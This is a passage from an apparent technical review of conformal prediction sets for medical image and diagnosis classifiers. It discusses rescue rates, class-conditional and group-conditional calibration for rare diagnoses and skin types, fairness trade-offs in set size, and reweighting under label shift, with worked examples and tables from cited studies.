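A set is most useful when the classifier's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) measured the rescue rate, which is how often the set contains the true label in such cases. They trained classifiers on microscope slides and gene activity from patients with breast or lung cancer, and built LAC sets with a 90% coverage target. Across four tasks, 79.7% of the misclassified samples had the true label in their set.

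One patient had a HER2-negative breast tumour, but the network gave this subtype a probability of 0.364 and the wrong subtype, HER2-low, 0.368. Based on the single label, the patient would have appeared eligible for a drug meant for HER2-low tumours. The prediction set contained both subtypes and "indeterminate", which would prompt further tests. But a doctor who saw the two nearly equal probabilities would also have hesitated.

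The 79.7% is less impressive than it sounds. A LAC set always contains the network's first choice unless it is empty, so when empty sets are rare, the rescue rate follows from two other numbers:

rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

This formula reproduces the published rates for all four tasks to within about a tenth of a percentage point. At a fixed coverage, a less accurate network has a higher rescue rate. For example, a network that guessed at random among three labels would be right a third of the time, and its rescue rate at 90% coverage would be 85%.

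The last column helps show how much of the rescue rate comes from long sets. It gives the rate expected if every set kept the network's first choice but filled its other places at random, calculated from the average set size.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy | Average size | Singletons | Rescue rate | With random extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: loss of heterozygosity (a type of DNA loss) | 3 | 60% | 1.99 | 24% | 76% | 49% |
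| Breast: subtype | 4 | 64% | 2.00 | 31% | 73% | 33% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 46% | 2.55 | 1% | 87% | 78% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 44% | 2.51 | 3% | 85% | 75% |

The last column is probably somewhat too low throughout, because sets tend to be longer for the patients the network gets wrong. Even so, most of the rescue rate in the two lung tasks comes from set length. Those sets leave out so few labels that random labels would do nearly as well. The sets for breast cancer subtypes do much better than random ones, so they contain information about which alternatives are plausible.

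### When there are only a few possible answers

Many medical tasks have just two answers, such as tumour or no tumour, so the only possible sets besides the empty one are either answer alone or both. Mehrtens and colleagues argue that conformal prediction has little practical value here. A method with 90% coverage might give 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. Or it might give 90% of patients both labels and 10% a wrong single label. In the second case, a doctor would learn something only from the single labels, all of which would be wrong. The coverage guarantee allows both cases, although their average set sizes differ (1.1 and 1.9).

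A more accurate network largely answers this objection. Suppose a network is right for 80% of patients and the target is 90%. Half of its mistakes then have to become two-label sets. This means giving both labels to 10% of patients if the network's confidence perfectly identifies its mistakes, and to 50% if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. For a network with 88% accuracy, the range is 2% to 17%.

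Sets also become less useful when the classifier's accuracy exceeds the coverage target, because some of them are empty. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) combined three networks to sort white blood cells into nine classes, with about 99% accuracy. They used LAC and report that the great majority of sets held one label. At targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7%. If every set had included the combined network's first choice, coverage would have been about 99% at every target. At the 80% target, about a fifth of the sets must therefore have been empty, although the first choice was correct for nearly all of those cells.

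A laboratory with such a network should set the coverage target above the network's accuracy, say at 99.5%, so that the sets flag some of the remaining mistakes. This requires at least 199 calibration cases, and many more for stable coverage. Mehmood and colleagues had 1,282 calibration images, but these came from only about six patients.

Finer labels can also make sets more informative, since a set of two out of seven diagnoses rules out more than a set of two out of two. They help only if the distinctions affect treatment. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and most predictions became uninformative as the coverage target rose. "Melanoma or nevus" rules out five conditions but leaves open whether to remove the lesion. In the lung tasks, the labels "upper lobe", "lower lobe" and "lung" overlap,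 because "lung" could describe a tumour in either lobe. Fine labels are worthwhile for Eye2Gene because a patient's prognosis and access to gene-specific trials depend on the exact gene.

More labels can also make lists too long to read, and some developers limit their length. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* describes PathAssist Derm, a 2026 tool that sorts skin biopsies into 17 classes and never lists more than three. Coverage can then be no higher than the share of patients whose diagnosis is among the network's top three. Eye2Gene's top five genes include the right one for 83.9% of patients, so a five-gene limit would keep its coverage below 90% at any cutoff.

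## Are rare and dangerous diagnoses covered as often as common ones?

Prediction sets that use one cutoff for all diagnoses usually cover rare and dangerous diagnoses less often than common ones. Overall coverage weights each diagnosis by its number of patients, so it depends mostly on the common diagnoses. For example, if 80% of a clinic's patients have a nevus and the sets include that diagnosis for 97% of them, overall coverage is 90% even if the sets include the right diagnosis for only 62% of the other patients.

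Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern on HAM10K, the skin image dataset in their tests. Overall coverage met the target, but only nevus (a mole) had coverage above it. Coverage for the other six conditions, including melanoma, fell below the target. A clinic would want the opposite, since missing a melanoma is far worse than missing a mole.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, report coverage by diagnosis for a larger skin task with a target of 80%. With one of their two networks, coverage was 80.7% overall but 53.6% for melanoma and 50% for squamous cell carcinoma. The largest category, "other or unknown", had 92.5%. The network's single best guess was right for 65.9% of the melanomas, so the sets contained the correct diagnosis less often than the best guess alone.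 LAC, the score used here, leaves out the best guess only when the set is empty, so at least 12% of the melanomas must have received empty sets. The target was below the network's accuracy of 85.8%, which makes empty sets likely. With the other network, overall coverage was 89.9%, an overshoot the paper does not explain, but coverage for melanoma was still only 77.4%.

Coverage differs between diagnoses when the network does worse on some than on others, which is common when it has seen few examples of them. Rarity alone does not cause the difference. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) found large gaps in coverage on everyday photographs, even though the classes were of roughly similar size. At a 90% target, coverage was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

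Rarity makes the shortfall larger. If 95% of patients have the common diagnosis, each extra point of coverage for them allows a 19-point shortfall among the other 5%. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that the shortfall grew with class imbalance in drug-screening data. When a disease is rarer than the accepted error rate, the sets can miss every case and still meet the overall coverage target. In one mammography dataset, 2.3% of the cases are malignant, so sets that never included malignancy could have 97.7% coverage.

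### A separate cutoff for each diagnosis

The standard solution is class-conditional calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. It changes the basic procedure as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by recorded diagnosis. Let n_y be the number of cases with diagnosis y.
2. Compute each case's score for its recorded diagnosis, as before.
3. For each diagnosis, sort its n_y scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉. This is the cutoff for that diagnosis alone.
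4. For a new patient, compare the score of every candidate diagnosis with that diagnosis's own cutoff, and keep those at or below it.

The guarantee then holds for each diagnosis y separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is the counting argument from the first section, restricted to one disease. A new melanoma patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration melanomas' scores. The calibration set therefore doesn't need to contain the diagnoses in their natural proportions, and a hospital can add rare cases from its archive if they resemble its future patients with that disease. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds if a disease becomes more or less common.

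Suppose the melanoma cutoff is 0.93 and the nevus cutoff is 0.45 (invented numbers). Melanoma then needs a probability of only 0.07 to enter a set, while nevus needs 0.55. A patient with 0.88 for nevus and 0.10 for melanoma gets both labels, whereas the shared cutoff of 0.78 would include only nevus. The melanoma cutoff applies to every patient, so many people with ordinary moles will also have melanoma in their sets.

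*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured this trade-off on 15 two-class datasets, including mammography, thyroid disease and hospital readmission. At a 90% target, a shared cutoff covered the rare class only 30.5% of the time, compared with 55.6% for APS and 92.2% for separate cutoffs. The average set grew from 1.04 labels to 1.36. These sizes and the share of sets without a single label imply that sets with both labels rose from about 8% to 37% of cases. All of these figures are averages over the 15 datasets, most of which are not medical.

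Testa, Brutti and Ferraro Petrillo (2026) report results for each class in *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction*. They used 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules with biopsy results and kept 1,000 for testing. On the rest they used cross-conformal prediction, which divides the data into ten parts and calibrates on each part with a model trained on the other nine.

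| Error rate α | Coverage, benign | Coverage, malignant | Sets with both labels | "Benign" alone: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 95% | 57% | 77% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 93% | 46% | 75% |
| 0.09 | 91% | 92% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 89% | 91% | 33% | 71% |

Coverage is nearly equal in the two classes, but at α = 0.05 more than half of the patients get a prediction set containing both classes. Testa and colleagues preferred α = 0.09, the largest value at which both classes met the target on the test images. The shortfall in coverage at α = 0.10 may be due to chance, since the test set probably held only about 290 benign nodules.

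The last column could mislead a doctor who relies on the class guarantee. At α = 0.09, 8% of the malignant nodules got a set without "malignant", but 27% of the nodules whose set contained only "benign" were malignant. Class-conditional coverage limits only the first percentage. The second depends on how common cancer is. About 71% of the training nodules were malignant, and a set containing only "benign" would be right more often in a clinic where a smaller share of nodules are malignant.

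### How many cases each diagnosis needs

The minimum sample size from the first section, 1/α − 1 calibration cases, now applies to each diagnosis separately. Each diagnosis therefore needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. A diagnosis with fewer cases than the minimum goes into every patient's set, whatever the image shows, while the others keep their own cutoffs.

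If a disease affects 1% of a clinic's patients, collecting 19 cases takes about 1,900 consecutive patients, and collecting 99 takes about 9,900. A random calibration set of 500 patients would contain about five cases.

Rare genetic diseases have too few patient records to calibrate a useful cutoff for each one. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with 10,374 patient records covering 780 diagnoses, an average of 13 per diagnosis. Their search system ranks 8,553 diseases, so 7,773 have no records. Even if the whole collection were used for calibration, separate cutoffs would put all 7,773 on every patient's list.

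Having the minimum number of calibration cases is also a weak assurance, because coverage varies so much between small calibration sets. With exactly 19 cases at a 95% target, the chance that true coverage for that disease is below 90% is 13.5%. For 10 cases at a 90% target, Ding and colleagues put the chance of coverage below 80% at 10.7%. A hospital that calibrated 50 diseases with 10 cases each at that target should expect about five to fall below 80%, without knowing which ones.

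### Pooling similar diagnoses

Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise in which several classes share a cutoff. They use one part of the calibration cases to group the classes, summarizing each class's scores by a few percentiles and applying a standard clustering algorithm to put classes with similar summaries together. They then pool the remaining cases within each group and compute one cutoff per group. Even medically unrelated diseases can end up in the same group if they are equally difficult for the network to classify.

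The guarantee holds for each group as a whole. It would hold for every class if all classes in a group had the same score distribution. If those distributions differ by at most ε (the largest gap between their cumulative curves), coverage for each class is at least 1 − α − ε.

The table shows the average set size for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with LAC and a 90% coverage target. The number in brackets is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the target.

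| Average calibration images per class | One shared cutoff | One per class | One per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 (5.2) | 354.4 (7.7) | 2.5 (4.9) |
| 20 | 1.9 (5.2) | 23.0 (5.4) | 2.7 (3.9) |
| 50 | 1.9 (5.3) | 5.1 (3.4) | 2.6 (3.1) |
| 75 | 1.9 (5.2) | 4.2 (2.8) | 2.7 (2.8) |

The 354 labels in the first row result mostly from the minimum sample size. When a random sample averages 10 images per class, about a third of the classes have fewer than the required nine, so every set includes them. Grouping classes avoids this and makes the sets only slightly larger. Ding and colleagues recommend grouping when there are roughly 20 to 75 cases per class, and separate cutoffs once even the rarest class has about 100.

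Grouping does little for the rarest diseases, however. Diseases with too few cases to be grouped reliably go back to a cutoff computed from all the calibration data, which caused the original problem. A dozen cases are also too few to estimate ε well.

Newer methods have a weaker goal. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, guarantee coverage averaged equally across diagnoses, so a disease with ten patients counts as much as one with a thousand. They keep one cutoff but weight each calibration case in inverse proportion to the size of its class, with a small correction for the limited data. Coverage of a single disease can still be poor. With 20 diagnoses, the average can be 95% even if the sets always miss one of them.

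*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) changes the score, in effect dividing the network's probability for each class by how common that class is. If 80% of patients have a nevus and 5% have melanoma, a melanoma probability of 0.12 becomes 2.4 and a nevus probability of 0.85 becomes about 1.1, so melanoma enters the set first. The paper also offers a way to set cutoffs between the shared one and the separate ones for each class. The methods still guarantee only overall coverage, and they were tested on plants and animals, not patients.

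### Limiting the errors among single labels

A doctor may care most about the cases in which the system names a single diagnosis, but class-conditional coverage does not control the error rate in those cases. Suppose that 100 melanoma patients get prediction sets with 90% coverage, so ten of the sets omit melanoma. If 60 patients get longer sets that all include melanoma, the ten misses fall among the 40 who get a single diagnosis, and 25% of those diagnoses are wrong.

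*SCRIB* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) sets a limit on this error rate for each class. It also uses one threshold per class, but it searches for the combination that gives the fewest patients more than one label while keeping every class within its limit. The limits can differ between classes, so a user can set a stricter limit for a dangerous disease.

The SCRIB paper compared its method with class-conditional cutoffs on heart recordings, sleep recordings and chest X-rays. On the heart recordings, where the error limit was 15%, error rates among single-label sets exceeded the limit by an average of 21.6 percentage points with class-conditional cutoffs and 0.9 points with SCRIB. A sleep neurologist also rated 50 of the sets for sleep recordings, giving SCRIB's sets an average of 3.86 out of 5 and sets with a shared threshold 3.42.

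SCRIB doesn't solve the shortage of data. The X-ray collection had only 34 COVID-19 images for tuning and testing combined, and SCRIB's advantage over the best alternative there could have been due to chance. Its guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but SCRIB tunes them on the available cases. Lin and colleagues suggest checking the error rates on a second set of cases, but a rare disease may not have one. SCRIB's limits on error rates also don't ensure that a set with several labels contains the right one.

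### Would the cases do more good in training?

Mehrtens and colleagues object that a hospital with enough cases to calibrate every class might do better to use them to train the classifier. A better classifier does give shorter sets, and no cutoff can make up for a very poor one. In the rare-disease records, none of the eight small language models that Jiang and colleagues tested ranked the right diagnosis first for more than 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Sets from these models that reliably covered such diseases would probably be too long to use.

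Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence on how training affects coverage, using a collection of mouth photographs with only 129 cancers. With an 80% target and a shared cutoff, overall coverage was 84%, but the prediction sets included cancer for only 15 of the 34 cancers in the test set (44%). After the researchers added 750 synthetic cancer images to the training data, coverage rose to 64 of 84 cancers (76%), but coverage of benign lesions fell from 84% to 67%.

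The two cancer figures come from different test sets. The researchers moved 50 real cancers from the training set to the test set after generating the synthetic images. Some synthetic training images may therefore be based on test photographs, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Even so, cancer coverage remained below the target. A separate cutoff for cancer could have raised it without any new images, because a cutoff for 80% coverage needs only four calibration cases of a diagnosis, and a random calibration set of the size used in the study would contain about 17 cancers. With that cutoff, cancer would have appeared on more patients' lists.

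A few dozen cases often add little to a training set but are enough to set a cutoff. A hospital also needs some cases outside the training data to measure how often the system misses the disease. When cases are very scarce, cross-conformal prediction, as used in the thyroid study, lets each case serve for both training and calibration. Its proven coverage guarantee is weaker, at roughly 1 − 2α, although coverage there stayed close to 1 − α in both classes.

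## Is every group of patients covered equally?

Coverage can differ between groups of patients, such as men and women, as well as between diagnoses. In an invented example, 900 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin. With one cutoff for everyone, the prediction sets contain the recorded diagnosis for 838 of the light-skinned patients and 62 of the dark-skinned patients. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but it is 93% for light-skinned patients and 62% for dark-skinned patients.

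Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalized coverage as a remedy. It requires the same target in every group that the user wants to protect. If A is the patient's group, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a.

### A separate cutoff for each group

To meet this requirement, a hospital sorts its calibration cases by group and computes a cutoff from each group's scores. It then compares the scores of all a new patient's candidate diagnoses with the cutoff for that patient's group. This is simpler than class-conditional calibration, where each candidate diagnosis needs its own cutoff because the true diagnosis is not yet known. The counting proof from the first section applies within each group.

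In the invented clinic, the cutoff might be 0.72 for light-skinned patients and 0.95 for dark-skinned ones. A diagnosis is then included in the set if its probability is at least 0.28 for a light-skinned patient, or at least 0.05 for a dark-skinned patient. If the network gives 0.70 to nevus, 0.20 to melanoma and 0.10 to benign keratosis, a light-skinned patient's set contains only nevus, while a dark-skinned patient's set contains all three. Coverage is now about 90% in both groups, but the dark-skinned patients get larger sets.

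Each group also needs enough calibration cases of its own. Even with 100 cases, a group's true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around a 90% target.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on a US survey of 15,656 people, using a neural network to predict an interval for how much medical care each person used. The target coverage was 90%. With one cutoff for everyone, all intervals were equally wide, and coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people. Separate cutoffs for the two groups brought coverage to about 90% in both. The intervals became 8% wider for white people and 6% narrower for non-white people.

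A different score, which adapts the width to each person, gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.4% in the two groups with a single cutoff. A better score can therefore nearly close a coverage gap without using group membership, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Evidence from skin images

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, applied equalized coverage to 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. They grouped the images by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and compared a shared cutoff with one cutoff per type. These are the differences between skin types at a 90% target:

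| Score | Cutoff | Coverage gap | Gap in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | Shared | 2.6 points | 3.5 conditions |
| APS | One per skin type | 2.4 points | 9.7 conditions |
| RAPS | Shared | 2.6 points | 3.6 conditions |
| RAPS | One per skin type | 2.2 points | 9.1 conditions |

Lu and colleagues describe these gaps as averages over all pairs of groups, but their printed formula divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. The true averages may therefore be only a third to two-fifths of the reported values.

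Separate cutoffs barely changed the coverage gap, which was already small, but nearly tripled the gap in set size. Chance may explain much of the original coverage gap, because only about 4% of the images, roughly 660, show skin type 6. If a fifth of those were test images, measured coverage for that type would have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points from chance alone.

The sets were largest for skin types 1 and 6. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because malignant conditions are more common in the images of light skin, and because the network had few images of type 6 to learn from. They see the unequal sizes as an advantage because they reflect real differences in uncertainty.

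*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) used the same image collection and also found little benefit from setting a separate cutoff for each skin type. At a 90% target, coverage for the worst-covered skin type was 86% with either a shared cutoff or separate ones. The average distance from the target was 1.88 percentage points with a shared cutoff and 1.76 with separate ones, a difference within the margin of error.

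Equalized coverage, like marginal coverage, can still hide missed cancers. In Lu and colleagues' data, only 9.6% of the images of skin type 6 show a malignant condition, so prediction sets that never included a malignant condition could still reach 90.4% coverage for that group.

A more recent study, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025), looked at sex, age and body site. The researchers added a small classifier for eight conditions to Derm Foundation, a large Google network already trained on skin images. They tested the model on 4,654 images, mostly from white patients, with an 80% coverage target. Most sets held one or two labels, and the pattern was similar for men and women. Lesions on the torso, the most common site, were relatively easy to classify.

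The researchers also counted how often the true label was among the two most likely labels in the set, and they report 80 to 100% for every condition, in both sexes and in all three age bands. These figures are hard to reconcile with their overall coverage, which almost exactly matched the 80% target. Every true label counted this way is in the set, so coverage should have been clearly higher than 80%.

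The study presents prediction sets as a measure of fairness, but it doesn't report coverage by sex, age or body site, or compute separate cutoffs for these groups. It therefore doesn't show whether coverage was equal. On a second dataset, from Asian patients, most sets held several labels. That dataset has 12 conditions instead of eight, so the larger sets are not evidence of a difference between ethnic groups.

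### Overlapping and unrecorded groups

A patient belongs to many groups at once, for example women, people over 65 and people with dark skin. Calibrating separately for every combination of groups can leave too few cases in each. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, simulated patients with six possible diagnoses, five age bands, four regions and two "colours", blue and grey. The age bands, regions and colours make 40 combinations. Only 10% of the patients were blue, so 1,000 calibration cases would give each of the 20 blue combinations about five. A 90% coverage target needs at least nine, so most blue patients would get a prediction set containing all six diagnoses.

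One method uses the data to choose which patient attribute to protect. The algorithm treats each calibration case in turn as a new patient and records whether the prediction set omits the correct diagnosis. It then finds the group with the highest miss rate and selects the attribute that defines it. If a rough statistical test suggests that this rate is above the target rate α, the algorithm calibrates again using only patients who share the new patient's value of that attribute, and adds the resulting diagnoses to the ordinary set.

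The simulation made blue patients harder to diagnose, and a shared cutoff covered too few of them. The adaptive method largely corrected this with only slightly larger sets on average. But it often failed to select any attribute when there were few cases. It also guarantees coverage only for the attribute it selects. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) builds on this approach by using groups that an algorithm learns from the data.

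*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method that guarantees coverage for overlapping groups without calibrating for every combination. Each group a patient belongs to adds its own contribution to the patient's cutoff. To use invented numbers, if the cutoff starts at 0.70 and the method adds 0.06 for women and 0.09 for people over 65, the cutoff for a 70-year-old woman is 0.85.

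The algorithm sets these contributions by minimizing a loss. At a 90% target, each calibration case adds to the loss 0.9 times the amount by which its score exceeds its cutoff, or 0.1 times the amount by which its score falls below it. If more than 10% of the women's scores were above their cutoffs, increasing the women's contribution would reduce the loss. So when the loss is as small as possible, about 10% of the scores in every group are above their cutoffs. The algorithm also includes the new patient, with trial values for the unknown score, so that the guarantee holds even with a limited number of calibration cases.

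For a group G, coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × share of patients in G).

With 20 groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 5% of patients, the last term is 40 percentage points. The group won't be undercovered, but the formula allows sets that list every diagnosis. With 10,000 cases, the term falls to 4 points.

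Groups are a special case of a more general guarantee. Let f be a function that gives each patient a weight, and let the indicator 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be 1 if the set contains the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. The method aims for

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every f in a class that the user chooses. If f is 1 for everyone, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it is coverage among women. Allowing every possible f would bring back the individual guarantee that the second section showed to be impossible.

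Weights can also vary gradually. Gibbs and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities and weighted each community by the share of its residents in each of four racial groups. Their method reached the 90% coverage target under all four weightings, while a single cutoff did not.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends coverage guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on both features and diagnosis, such as women with melanoma. It also allows a patient to belong to a group with some probability.

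*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes that, among people with the same true outcome, coverage should be equal across groups. It argues that this generally conflicts with equalized coverage, which requires each group to have the same overall coverage. For example, suppose the sets include the right diagnosis for 80% of melanoma patients and 95% of nevus patients, in both sexes. If melanoma accounts for 40% of the men's lesions and 10% of the women's, overall coverage is 89% for men and 93.5% for women. The conflict disappears if coverage is also the same for melanoma as for nevus, but guaranteeing this in both sexes requires enough cases of each diagnosis in each sex.

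Most of these methods also need a record of each patient's group. Many image collections do not include skin type, and Romano and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers from using attributes such as race.

Kaur and colleagues look for patients about whom the network is probably overconfident, which doesn't require group labels. They measure the distance from the patient's image to the nearest training image with a diagnosis other than the network's first choice, and divide it by the distance to the nearest training image with the first-choice diagnosis. The result is called a trust score, and a low score suggests that the first choice is wrong. They then use the method of Gibbs and colleagues to adjust the cutoff according to the trust score and the network's confidence.

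On the skin photographs, this raised coverage for the worst-covered skin type from 86% to 87%, which is within the margin of error, and the average set grew from 27.3 conditions to 30.2. On ImageNet, the everyday photographs from the previous section, the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. A hospital that wants to know whether its sets fail dark-skinned patients still needs to record skin type, at least for a test sample.

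### Does equal coverage lead to fairer decisions?

A prediction set helps patients only if it improves someone's decision. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that equalizing coverage across groups can make decisions less fair. They ran a preregistered experiment with 600 people recruited online, who were not selected for medical training, and none of the tasks was medical. Participants named a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, named an occupation from a short biography, or identified the emotion in an actor's voice. The groups were defined by age band for the people photographed and by sex for the people described or recorded.

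For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four conditions: no help, sets with a shared cutoff, sets with a separate cutoff for each group, and sets from a fixed probability threshold, much like LAC. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage. Each participant answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds.

The researchers measured the benefit for each group with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets divided by the odds without them. The last column shows the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, so 1.00 means every group benefited equally.

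| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Gap in average size | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared cutoff | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Cutoff per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Fixed threshold | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Shared cutoff | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Cutoff per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Fixed threshold | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
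| Voices | Shared cutoff | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Cutoff per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Fixed threshold | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, the benefit was less equal across groups with separate cutoffs than with a shared one. For photographs of the youngest people, the odds ratio rose from 1.34 with a shared cutoff to 1.37 with separate ones. For photographs of the oldest people, it fell from 1.08 to 0.91, which suggests that participants did slightly worse with the separate-cutoff sets than without help.

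Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the network's unequal accuracy across groups. A shared cutoff gives too little coverage to the group that the network classifies less accurately, so equalizing coverage makes that group's sets larger and the other group's smaller. People answer more accurately with small sets, especially singletons, so the group with smaller sets benefits more. Across the experiments, unequal benefit was associated with differences in set size and in the share of singletons, but not with differences in coverage. The researchers therefore recommend equalizing average set size or the share of singletons across groups.

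The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the evidence for the problem. No participant saw sets designed to have the same average size in every group. In the biography task, the fixed threshold produced sets of almost identical average size for men and women, yet the benefit was as unequal as with separate cutoffs. In the photograph task, the fixed threshold produced a larger gap in set size than the shared cutoff but a smaller inequality of benefit. Set size probably matters, but it can't fully explain the unequal benefit.

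The results are also uncertain. Only about 160 answers per condition were about photographs of the oldest people, and neither odds ratio for that group differs significantly from 1. Even if separate cutoffs made no real difference, the benefit would by chance look less equal with them in all three tasks one time in eight. The researchers also tuned the scores' penalties separately for the two kinds of cutoff, so the sets differed in more than the cutoffs.

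The participants, unlike doctors, also had to pick one answer, and all mistakes counted the same. A doctor who sees a long list can order a biopsy or ask a colleague. One argument for equalized coverage, made by Zhou and Sesia, is that longer sets show decision makers where a model is less reliable, so they can be more cautious. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that some people will see unequal lengths as unfair in themselves. They reply that the difference in information is real, and that hiding it would remove a reason to collect more data or measure more useful features for the disadvantaged group.

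Longer lists may sometimes be unavoidable. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when the remaining ambiguity makes large sets necessary. If photographs of one group contain less information about the diagnosis, sets of equal size will miss the diagnosis more often in that group. In the invented clinic, shortening the dark-skinned patients' lists again would bring back the 38 misses in 100. A missed melanoma could be fatal, and an experiment with occupations and voices can't show that shorter lists would justify that many misses.

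*Beyond Procedure* (2026) adds to the case for equal set size. It recommends computing a separate cutoff for each cluster of similar labels, an approach Ding and colleagues developed for rare classes, because this reduces differences in set size without using group membership. Until someone tests both options with clinicians, equal coverage seems safer for medical use. A hospital should still report each group's average set size and share of sets with only one diagnosis, because one group's sets can be too long to help even when coverage is equal. Only a classifier that works equally well for both groups can give them equal coverage with equally short sets.

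## What happens when a disease is more common than in the calibration data?

Coverage can fall when a disease becomes more common, even if the AI model and the disease have not changed. In an invented example, 5% of the lesions at a skin clinic are melanomas and the rest are benign. The clinic aims for 96.5% coverage, and its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of the benign lesions and 70% of the melanomas. Overall coverage is (0.95 × 98%) + (0.05 × 70%) = 96.6%. A referral clinic, which sees suspicious lesions sent by other doctors, then adopts the system with the same cutoff. Melanomas make up 40% of its lesions, so coverage there is (0.60 × 98%) + (0.40 × 70%) = 86.8%.

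Statisticians call this change label shift. The diagnoses have new frequencies, but patients with any given diagnosis look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, write this as q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y), where p denotes probabilities in the old population and q those in the new one. They consider this assumption reasonable in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. In a pandemic, for example, many more people have the disease, but its symptoms may not change.

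The loss of coverage equals the increase in melanoma's share multiplied by the gap in coverage between the two diagnoses, which is 0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points. Overall coverage would rise if melanoma became rarer, and it would not change if the sets covered both diagnoses equally.

Mehrtens and colleagues showed this problem in their networks for detecting tumour tissue, which were about 98% accurate. They resampled the test images to change the proportions of tumour and normal tissue, without altering any image or using a new hospital's slides. Coverage met the target on the original test set but fell short on the resampled one.

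### Reweighting the calibration cases

Podkopaev and Ramdas correct the cutoff by giving each calibration case a weight that depends on its recorded diagnosis:

w(y) = q(y) / p(y).

In the example, each melanoma gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each benign lesion 0.60/0.95 = 0.63.

The reason for these weights comes from the counting proof in the first section. That proof mixes the new patient's file with the calibration files and treats every file as equally likely to be the new one. If the new patient comes from the referral clinic, a melanoma file is a better guess than a benign one. Under label shift,

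q(x, y) = p(x | y) · q(y) = p(x, y) · w(y),

so the chance that a file is the new patient's is proportional to its weight. A melanoma file is about 13 times as likely to be the new one as a benign file. The cutoff therefore has to capture a share 1 − α of the total weight, instead of a share 1 − α of the cases:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score and give each its weight.
2. For a candidate diagnosis y, add up all the weights, plus w(y) for the new patient.
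3. Starting from the smallest score, add up the weights again until they reach 1 − α of that total. The score at that point is the cutoff for y. If the calibration cases never reach it, y goes on the list automatically.
4. Keep y if its score is at or below its cutoff.

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary procedure.

Suppose the first clinic's calibration set has 950 benign lesions, with weights that add up to 600, and 50 melanomas, with weights that add up to 400. With melanoma as the candidate, the total weight is 1,008, and the required weight is 96.5% of that, or 972.7. With "benign" as the candidate, the required weight is 965.6. If the running total jumps from 964.8 to 972.8 at a melanoma with a score of 0.95, then 0.95 is the cutoff for both candidates.

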